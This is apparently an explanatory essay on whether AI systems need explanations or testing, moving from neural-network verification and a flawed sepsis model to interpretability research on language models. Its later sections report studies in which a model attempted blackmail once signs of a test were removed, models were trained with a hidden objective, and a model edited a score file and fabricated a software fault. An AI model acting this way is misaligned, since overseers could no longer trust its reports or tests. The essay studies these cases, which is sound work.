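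The simplest method uses *interval bounds*. Imagine a tiny hospital model with a single unit that combines two inputs:

z = 2a − b + 0.5

Here a is a patient's pulse and b is her blood pressure, each on a scale the engineers chose, and the model raises an alert if z is positive. Her readings are a = 1 and b = 0.5, but each could be wrong by up to 0.1, so a could be in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6].

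Since a raises z and b lowers it, z is smallest when a is as low as possible and b as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

lowest z = 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7

highest z = 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.3

So z lies in [1.7, 2.3] and is positive for every pair of readings in the box, which means that no measurement error of up to 0.1 can turn off the alert. Two lines of arithmetic have proved this for infinitely many cases. A million random tests without a failure would have shown only that such errors probably turn off the alert less than three times in a million.

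Real networks have many layers, and interval bounds get looser from one layer to the next. Suppose a second unit calculates w = a + b, which lies in [1.3, 1.7], and the alert now goes off if

y = z − w − 0.05

is positive. Taking the highest w from the lowest z gives y = −0.05, so it looks as though the alert might fail. But z reaches its lowest value only when a = 0.9, and w reaches its highest only when a = 1.1, and the same patient can't have both. Writing y in terms of the readings gives y = a − 2b + 0.45, which never falls below 0.15. The alert is safe, but the method is too crude to prove it.

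One remedy is to split the box and deal with each part separately:

- If a is between 0.9 and 1, the lowest z is 1.7 and the highest w is 1.6, so y is at least 0.05.
- If a is between 1 and 1.1, the lowest z is 1.9 and the highest w is 1.7, so y is at least 0.15.

Both are positive, which completes the proof. With a large network, the number of parts can become unmanageable. Splitting every part in two ten times produces 1,024 parts, and doing it 100 times produces more than 10³⁰. Much of the research in this field seeks tighter bounds so that fewer splits are needed.

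### How large a network can be

Researchers compare their verification programs in an annual competition. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The following year it had eleven teams and 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property that the program must prove or refute, and a time limit. These are some of the networks from 2026:

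| Network | Task | Internal numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Classifying small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying large pictures | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The last of these is bigger than ResNet, but the table shows only that the organisers set problems about it, not whether anyone solved them. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

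The transformers better illustrate the difficulty. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team that proposed these networks used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual components. The property to be proved is also modest, namely that no change of up to 1/255 in the value of any pixel alters the label. The team left out pictures for which a simple proof worked, and most of those for which an adversarial search, allowed 1,000 starts of 100 steps each, found a failure. For most of the remaining pictures, the search had found no failure, but that didn't prove that none existed. The two networks also label only about 60% of pictures correctly, so a proof that a label is stable doesn't show that it is correct.

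A verification program can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives only 10 for a correct one. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the second-placed program, in two months. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network can violate a proved property when an output is extremely close to the boundary. Durán and Jongsma's argument about explanation programs applies here too, because anyone who relies on a verifier needs a reason to trust it. The problem is less serious when the verifier reports a fault, since anyone can check the fault by running the network on that input.

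For a hospital, deciding what to prove about a model may be harder than coping with the model's size. A model that uses a few dozen readings has far fewer inputs than an image classifier. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that people accept without explanation, and the competition's version of it has only five inputs.

### Only what someone has specified

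The examples that developers train a system on describe what they want from it, but Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that this description is "never complete, it's only partial". A developer can't verify a requirement that nobody has specified, so a proof may be flawless and still leave out what matters most. (Kohli was talking about specification and testing, and he makes no claim about why people want explanations.)

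Some of the competition's problems involve checking whether a larger input always produces a larger output. A similar check that a history of asthma never lowers the pneumonia model's predicted risk would have exposed the fault at once, but only if someone had thought to check the effect of asthma.

Kohli offers an encouraging precedent for the distrust account. Operating systems crashed often in the 1980s and 1990s, and decades of work on testing and formal verification have made crashes rare without most users needing to understand the code. Wiblin replied that a crash is at least obvious, while a machine-learning system might keep doing something nobody intended. Kohli answered that ordinary software can also fail in ways that aren't obvious. That is true, but engineers could agree that a crash was a fault without first settling what each user wanted from the computer, whereas a risk score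 that is wrong for one kind of patient looks just like a correct one.

Mądry is more doubtful about specification. Researchers usually define robustness as resistance to changes below a certain size, which leaves out ordinary changes such as different weather or a different time of day in a photograph. He asks whether anyone can write down all the changes that matter, and adds that trying to do so goes against the reason for using machine learning, since people tend to use it for tasks whose rules they can't state. He would put more effort into monitoring and auditing systems and less into certifying them.

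### A sepsis model that passed the wrong test

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a medical-record software company, used data from 405,000 patient encounters to develop a model that predicts sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

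*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case. An alert could help most when doctors have not treated a patient in time, and the model identified 183 such patients, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

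Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. It would also miss more cases. Changing the threshold could not improve the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Karandeep Singh, who led the research, traced the discrepancy to Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he says that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition. Under that definition, the model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. This is the kind of incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim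 describe, and testing the model on another 405,000 encounters with the same definition would not have revealed it.

Conditions in use also differed from those in testing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. External tests have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

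Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version adopted an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To compare them, they set the alert threshold in each system at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

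| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, but a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss many of the cases it expected to catch. False alarms were still common, and the study didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

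The case mostly supports the distrust account. People had good reason to doubt the engineering, and external validation rather than explanation exposed the problem. The better model is also harder to read, a trade London would accept. But Epic changed several things at once, and all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

For good testing to protect patients, hospitals also have to act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the first study appeared, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original model.

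### Whether looking inside helps to write the specification

An explanation could have helped with part of the sepsis problem. The original model was a logistic regression, which people can read if they have the weights, but Epic kept it proprietary. Wong and colleagues suggest in a 2026 study that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. An outside doctor who saw a weight for antibiotics might well have asked whether the model was just detecting that a colleague already suspected an infection. She could then have proposed a specification, for example that the model must identify patients before anyone has ordered treatment. She would still have needed a test to discover that the AUC was 0.63.

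The weights wouldn't have shown her that the training data relied on billing codes. To learn that, she would have needed what Selbst and Barocas call for, an account of how developers made the model.

Inspection revealed the tag in the horse photographs and the role of chest pain in the pneumonia model. Once the researchers knew about the tag, they could state a precise requirement that anyone could test: removing the tag must not change the label.

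Experts achieved these successes, though, and the participants in Adebayo's study of planted faults did much worse. Mądry adds that complex models often work so differently from human reasoning that people may not be able to understand a correct explanation. People are also more likely to notice something odd that a model uses than something important that it doesn't use.

Engineers can sometimes find a missing requirement without any explanation. Mądry describes a tool that collects a model's mistakes and looks for what they have in common. For a model that recognises cats, the easy pictures showed cats indoors and the hard ones showed them outside, and the tool could describe this difference in words. An engineer can then add a requirement that the model recognise cats outdoors. But the tool needs mistakes to work on, so it can't find a fault like the one in the pneumonia data, where the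 model's predictions matched the records.

### The evidence behind authorised medical devices

Much of this argument assumes that someone has tested the system thoroughly. The public record doesn't show such testing for many AI medical devices sold in the United States. Nearly all of them reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturer doesn't have to try the device on patients first. Prescription drugs do have to be tested on patients, so comparing AI devices with them overstates how well the devices have been tested.

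Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three of those trials mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival. This is probably an undercount, because they found the trials through links on the FDA's pages, which may not list every trial. Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and a hospital might reasonably accept a program that measures tumours without one if the measurements are accurate.

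Evidence of accuracy is more common, though still patchy. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 and none for 218, and couldn't tell for the other 180. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found reports of randomised trials for only six. Fewer than half the devices had a reported sample size, and the median reported size was 300. By the rule of three, even a perfect record on 300 patients would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1%.

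It is less clear that the untested devices are worse. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But recall rates also varied with the type of device, from 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware to 2.1% for standalone programs. After adjusting for this and other differences, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Healthcare Dive reports that the 2025 study of recalls also found more recalls among devices without clinical validation, and that about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation.

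A doctor can reasonably distrust an untested device without proof that untested devices fail more often, because the manufacturer should provide evidence that the device works.

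## The same dispute over large language models

A *large language model* is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then to behave as an assistant. A sepsis model has one job, even if its makers defined it badly, but people can use a language model for many, from drafting a wedding speech to managing a company's email. Nobody has written a full specification for such a system. Companies publish principles for their models, but nobody can check "be honest" the way a hospital can check whether an alert arrives within a minute. Kohli's point that a specification is only ever partial therefore applies to almost everything a language model does.

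Testers can still measure a great deal, such as how often a model answers medical exam questions correctly. Testing for situations nobody has listed is harder, especially when people are trying to make the model misbehave. A *jailbreak*, for example, is a message worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. So many wordings are possible that a model can refuse every jailbreak in a test and still answer the next one somebody invents.

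### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three assumes that a system treats a test case like any other. A sepsis model has to, because it receives the same kinds of readings in testing and in use. A language model may not, because the text of a test often contains clues that it is a test, such as a dilemma that is too neat to be real.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Recognition here means that something in the model's output or internal numbers distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It needn't involve awareness, and it undermines a test only if the model then behaves differently.

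In a bad case, a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails at its usual rate, p, when it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the test cases, its failure rate in the test is (1 − r)p, and the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

The table shows what a clean record on 10,000 cases would then prove:

| Share of test cases recognised | Highest failure rate in use that fits the record |
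|---|---|
| 2% | 0.031% |
| 20.6% | 0.038% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 100% | no limit |

Tests for serious misconduct are often the most contrived, so a model might recognise all of those as tests and few of the others. An average of 20.6% could then include a group of uninformative tests, even though the reported rise would barely weaken a test whose cases were all alike. The tester also doesn't know r. She can count the cases in which the model writes that it is in a test, but it may recognise others without writing so.

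A defender of the distrust account could answer that engineers should build better tests. They could use records of real conversations and keep checking the model after release, when there is no test for it to detect. This is a good answer for small, frequent faults, but not for a fault so harmful that it must not happen even once.

### One tool for several purposes

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He thinks the answers may be informative, but that nobody should rely on them. He wants researchers to develop the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would reveal a tendency to deceive or a vulnerability to jailbreaks whatever the model said.

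Amodei expects the same research to serve other purposes. He writes that lenders can't use opaque models where the law requires them to explain mortgage decisions, and that biologists learn little from a model that predicts DNA sequences well if they can't understand the patterns it uses. So his essay contains the fault-finding account, the discovery account and something close to the entitlement account.

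These purposes may need different tools. A scan that detected deceit wouldn't help the Northside applicant, because her bank's model wasn't deceiving anyone. Amodei also declares a commercial interest, saying that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. He tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability themselves. His goal is for Anthropic to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

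### Reading a word inside a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a trained network's internal computations from the numbers inside it. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare that people want explanations that make sense to them, even if they aren't causally correct, whereas his field prioritizes getting the mechanism right.

A language model passes each word of a text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, which I will call a state, and the last layer's state determines the next word. The earlier states look meaningless, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read them with a method called the Jacobian lens.

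The method measures how a tiny change to a middle state would change the final states, both at that word and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a grid of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is the state, then

score of a word = u · (J h),

where u holds the weights that the model itself uses to turn a final state into a score for that word. (The full method also rescales the result.) A high score means that such a state generally makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text.

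Suppose that a state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and that combining u with J gives the weights (3, −1) for "spider" and (−1, 3) for "ant". The scores are

spider: 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5

ant: −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1

so the lens reads "spider". To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers can exchange the two scores and let the model continue. In this example they would change the state to (1, 2), which gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 5.

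Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude answered 8 when given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens found it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer changed to 6. This resembles cutting the tag out of the horse photograph, except that the researchers made the change inside the network.

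The lens doesn't capture everything the model does. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named the language as French and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model's most routine work seems to bypass the patterns that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them too. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and in roughly the first third of the layers its readings are mostly noise.

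### Removing the signs of a test

The same team used the lens to study whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning. The lens detected the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

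The researchers then deleted the patterns for about 30 words and word fragments of this kind, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. The original runs had no blackmail attempts, which by the rule of three would have put the rate below 1.7%.

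The model's written remarks that it was being tested probably don't explain the whole difference. About 52 of the original runs didn't mention a test. If the model had attempted blackmail in 7% of those, about four attempts would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. So either the model often recognised the test without writing it down, or deleting the patterns changed its behaviour in some other way. The second possibility is hard to rule out, because a model that has lost the concept of fiction may be abnormal in several ways. Even after the deletion, the model declined to blackmail in the large majority of runs, often giving ethical reasons in its reasoning.

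This is some of the best evidence that testing alone isn't enough for language models, but it came from a test. Through inspection, the researchers learned what was wrong with the first test and how to run a better one.

### Looking for a planted objective

Adebayo's team planted false clues in image classifiers to see whether explanations would reveal them. Sam Marks and other researchers at Anthropic did something similar with a language model. Developers commonly train an assistant using a reward model, a second model that scores the assistant's answers. Marks's team trained their language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this objective from users. Then they asked several teams to find out what was wrong with it.

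Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that most of the teams found the objective. Some had a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that re-describes a network's state as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection, in the hope that each pattern matches a recognisable concept. The winning team had this tool, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well, which suggests that the investigator mattered as well as the tool. Amodei, describing an exercise of this kind, reports only that some successful teams used interpretability productively. So inspection can help find a hidden objective, but these accounts don't show how much it adds to a good investigation of the model's behaviour.

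Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. They counted how often "reward" or "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words just as the model began to answer. The words appeared with requests for recipes, but also with questions unrelated to the objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a model without the planted objective. On this test the lens did better than the heat maps in Adebayo's study, which often made a sound model look faulty.

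But the researchers already knew to count the words "reward" and "bias". In their examples, these appeared among unremarkable words like "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who knew nothing about the objective might not have noticed them. A second model, whose training had led it to cheat on programming tasks, would have been easier to catch. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". The lens showed nothing unusual on requests that didn't involve programming, so an auditor would have had to try a programming request.

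Companies now publish the results of their own checks on a new model in a *system card*. The team tried the lens on cases from these checks, including Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. In one case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false figures. In another, the model failed to find a fault in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model began to do this. Anyone who read the full record of the model's actions could have caught both deceptions, so here the lens mostly added evidence about what had led to them.

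The lens was more useful in a case from the audit of Opus 4.5, an earlier model. An auditor had supplied forged search results about Anthropic, and the model left them out of its answer without saying why. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. An auditor who saw only the answer might have concluded that the model was suppressing bad news about its maker.

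These readings still need interpretation. The lens showed "fake" when a scenario was artificial, when search results were forged, and when the model itself was fabricating something. An alarm triggered by that word would catch some fraud but also flag many cases of justified suspicion.

### How much of a model anyone could understand

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole approach is mistaken because researchers who trace individual neurons and circuits are working at the wrong level. He compares large models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule.

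His main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind is too short to capture what an advanced model does. The model's numbers fill terabytes, while the explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary has to leave things out, and these will tend to be rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

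Hendrycks also thinks the field has a poor record. Researchers who studied the language model BERT found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds in a different collection of texts. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

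The argument about length is a convincing reply to anyone who hopes for a short and complete explanation of a model, but a weaker one to someone with a narrow question. A doctor can't describe a patient's whole body in a paragraph, but she can say whether he has a fever. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a model that deceives people only in unusual circumstances may look normal in every summary of how it usually works.

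Hendrycks favours a different way of looking inside models, *representation engineering*, which finds patterns spread across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. The blackmail experiment did much the same thing, although it came from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, he was criticising. The two disagree partly about which level to study and partly about how far anyone will get. The figures in Amodei's own essay suggest that a great deal remains to be found. Anthropic identified over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

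Nanda once hoped that researchers could understand everything important in a model. Early in his career, he worked out from a small network's internal numbers exactly how it did a simple kind of arithmetic, and he thought this approach might achieve a great deal. He told 80,000 Hours that it hadn't worked out well for large models. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because there will always be enough unexplained activity to conceal deception. But he doubts that any other method can provide a guarantee either, and he compares asking for one to asking for proof that a particular person will never betray you. He now wants to combine several safeguards, with interpretability as a useful part, and he doesn't think his change of mind is a reason to give up on the field.

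His favourite tool is the *probe*, which is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. Researchers record a model's internal numbers on requests labelled harmful or harmless, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. Nanda and his colleagues found that when a jailbreak made a model comply with a harmful request, they could still tell from its internal numbers that the request was harmful. A probe could therefore catch harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, and it takes little enough computation to run on every request. The interviewer mentioned a success rate of 99.9%, and Nanda warned that people would find this more impressive than they should. The probe detected harmful requests from users, not harmful intentions in the model, and nobody had yet tried very hard to fool it.

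In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now chooses tasks that are connected to a definite safety goal and on which it can measure success with today's models. He judges a method of explanation by testing it, which brings him closer to the distrust account than his job title suggests.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, defends the more ambitious hope in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Some skeptics think that networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that networks are closed and deterministic, and that people designed and built them, so they should be easier to understand than biology, which biologists haven't given up on. Others say that AI is a branch of engineering and needs results more than theories. He answers that structural engineers still need a theory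 of wind. He also lists cases, going back to an image classifier in 2013, in which studying how a network works led to a better network.

On safety, however, Potts concedes that he has no success story. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internals. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely for now on a huge amount of adversarial testing. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

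Anthropic's later work may come closer to the success he wanted. Results from the lens suggested that the calculations a model doesn't write out use patterns for things it might write later. Gurnee and colleagues therefore interrupted a model during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections. According to Anthropic, the model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks. When the researchers deleted the new ethical patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. If other laboratories can repeat this, an idea about a model's internal workings will have produced a safer model.

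### Two researchers, two reasons

Been Kim, who worked on teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In October 2025 she and Nanda gave a joint interview, *Explaining AI explainability*, to Conor Griffin. Nanda does his work mainly for safety, because he wants people to be able to control AI systems much more powerful than today's. He also mentioned the harm present systems do and scientific curiosity about intelligence. Kim put more emphasis on what people can learn, and compared a user and a language model to a student and a teacher. Both said part of their research aims to give ordinary users more power over the systems they use.

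Kim's comparison comes from *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues, 2025), which suggests that a language model could help people understand it through conversation. Like a good teacher, the model would keep track of what the user already understands and choose its explanations accordingly. This would address the old complaint that MYCIN gave everyone the same explanation, and it might help with the search for shared concepts that Truong and colleagues describe.

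The proposal would be a poor way to catch a deceptive model, because such a model could teach its user something false. Nanda seems to agree, since he has said he doubts that it is particularly suited to understanding models that may be deceptive. He has also said that the proposal was mainly Kim's idea and that he doesn't plan to work on it himself.

The difference between them matters for the distrust account. If someone could guarantee that a model would never deceive or harm anyone, Nanda would lose his main reason for looking inside it. Kim would lose very little, because people could still learn from a model they trusted completely. A better test of the model would therefore weaken his reason for wanting explanations much more than hers, even though the two can share an employer, a field and even a paper.

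### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. These steps are more text from the same model, and they may not describe the computation that led to the answer. They still look like the explanation people have been asking for, because they are in plain English, take no extra work to obtain, and are written before the answer instead of afterwards.

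Some of that computation never appears in the model's output. When Claude had to copy out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but Claude wrote only the sentence. Models can also describe their own methods wrongly. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them.

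Another lens experiment closely resembles Norvig's complaint that people decide first and explain later. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Then they asked again, but wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, choosing the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue fluently for the researchers' choice. Meanwhile, the lens showed the word "BUT" in capitals, far more strongly than when the answer matched the model's earlier choice.

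(When they filled in a factual error instead, such as the wrong capital city, the model nearly always corrected it or stopped. So it doesn't defend everything that appears in its own answer.)

Written reasoning can still be good evidence. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so on a long problem it often has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A plan that needs many steps is therefore more likely to leave traces in the text than a quick decision. In the blackmail scenario, the written reasoning mentioned the test in 71% of runs, which was a useful warning even if it was incomplete. Kim is more cautious because she thinks machines work so differently from people that nobody should assume human language captures what they do.

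The evidence may also get worse. Nanda told Wiblin that being able to monitor models by reading their reasoning was remarkably convenient but "very fragile", and that developers had to avoid doing anything that would spoil it.

The problem is more immediate for the people a decision affects. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans and sends each applicant the reasoning the model wrote. A rejected applicant might receive a clear, polite letter that gives sensible grounds specific to her case. She would still not know whether those grounds caused the refusal, and the Court of Justice requires companies to describe the procedure they actually applied.

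## How laws and policy debates run the different aims together

A bank that sends out letters like that could claim to be transparent, and so could one that published its model's error rates or let an auditor examine the model's inner workings. Laws and policies often call for "transparency" or "explainability" without making clear which of these they mean, so people who want different things can all support them.

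*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) compared policy documents published in the EU, the United States and Britain since 2018, and found that many relied on "coarse notions" of explanation. In 2019, for example, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a principle of "explicability", which it linked to both users' trust and people's ability to challenge decisions. These are different aims, since good test results might lead users to trust a lending system but wouldn't help someone refused a loan to challenge the decision.

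### Article 13 of the AI Act

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, and the provider is the company that developed it.

Article 13 doesn't specify what kind of interpretation it requires. Suppose the hospital's deterioration model counts as high-risk and gives a patient a score of 8 out of 10. A nurse could interpret the score by knowing that 30 of every 100 patients with that score deteriorate within a day, or by knowing which of the patient's readings produced it.

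On the distrust account, the first kind is enough. The provider must supply instructions that state the accuracy it found in testing, any known circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. The provider of an opaque model could comply by covering all this in the manual and explaining what an 8 means. Listing the most important readings beside every alert would not make a provider compliant if it had hardly tested the model.

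A reader with the fault-finding account in mind would want the nurse to be able to notice when the model goes wrong. The opaque model with the excellent manual might fail this requirement, because she couldn't tell an 8 caused by falling blood pressure from an 8 caused by a loose sensor. Parts of the text support this reading. The instructions must describe human oversight measures, including technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

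*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from a similar reading and argues that a provider who relies on SHAP rankings from a single model fails Article 13 whenever inputs are correlated. When two inputs rise and fall together, as pulse and breathing rate often do, retraining the model from a different random starting point may change which of them ranks as most important. The paper presents this conclusion as its own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed.

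That conclusion seems too strong. The hospital runs one trained model at a time, and a ranking can be true of that model even if a retrained one would rank the inputs differently. The instability matters more if the nurse takes the ranking as a fact about her patients, or if an update reverses it overnight. And if Article 13 requires only good evidence of performance, the provider does not need the ranking to comply.

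The discovery account hardly fits Article 13, which concerns the use of outputs. On this reading, a provider would have to describe the patterns its model had found so that a medical researcher could test them elsewhere, and a well-tested model with complete instructions would fail to comply if she learned nothing from it. The text does not support such a requirement.

The entitlement account fits only indirectly, because Article 13 gives information to the deployer, not the person affected. A bank could receive a perfect manual and still send applicants a one-line refusal. On this reading, the provider would have to tell the bank enough about the grounds for each score, and error rates alone would not be enough. That would make sense alongside Article 86, because the bank needs that information to explain its decisions. But Article 13 ties the "type and degree" of transparency to the duties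 in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

By itself, the text mostly fits the distrust account, with some support for fault-finding. The recital that introduces it is broader. As *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes it, deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works", evaluate it, and know its strengths and limitations. A hospital could do the last two without understanding how the system works.

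Commentators have read still more into Article 13. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) takes it to cover explaining models, tracing data and telling people they are dealing with an AI, for regulators and auditors as well as users. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques as a way to meet several parts of the Article.

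*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) states that the EU AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems". But Article 13 of the Act doesn't contain the word "explainability". Its closest requirement is to describe, "where applicable", any technical capability the system has for providing information "relevant to explain its output". The same paragraph of the paper then discusses the GDPR's right to human intervention and whether interpretability could show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. The next paragraph is about teaching chess concepts to grandmasters.

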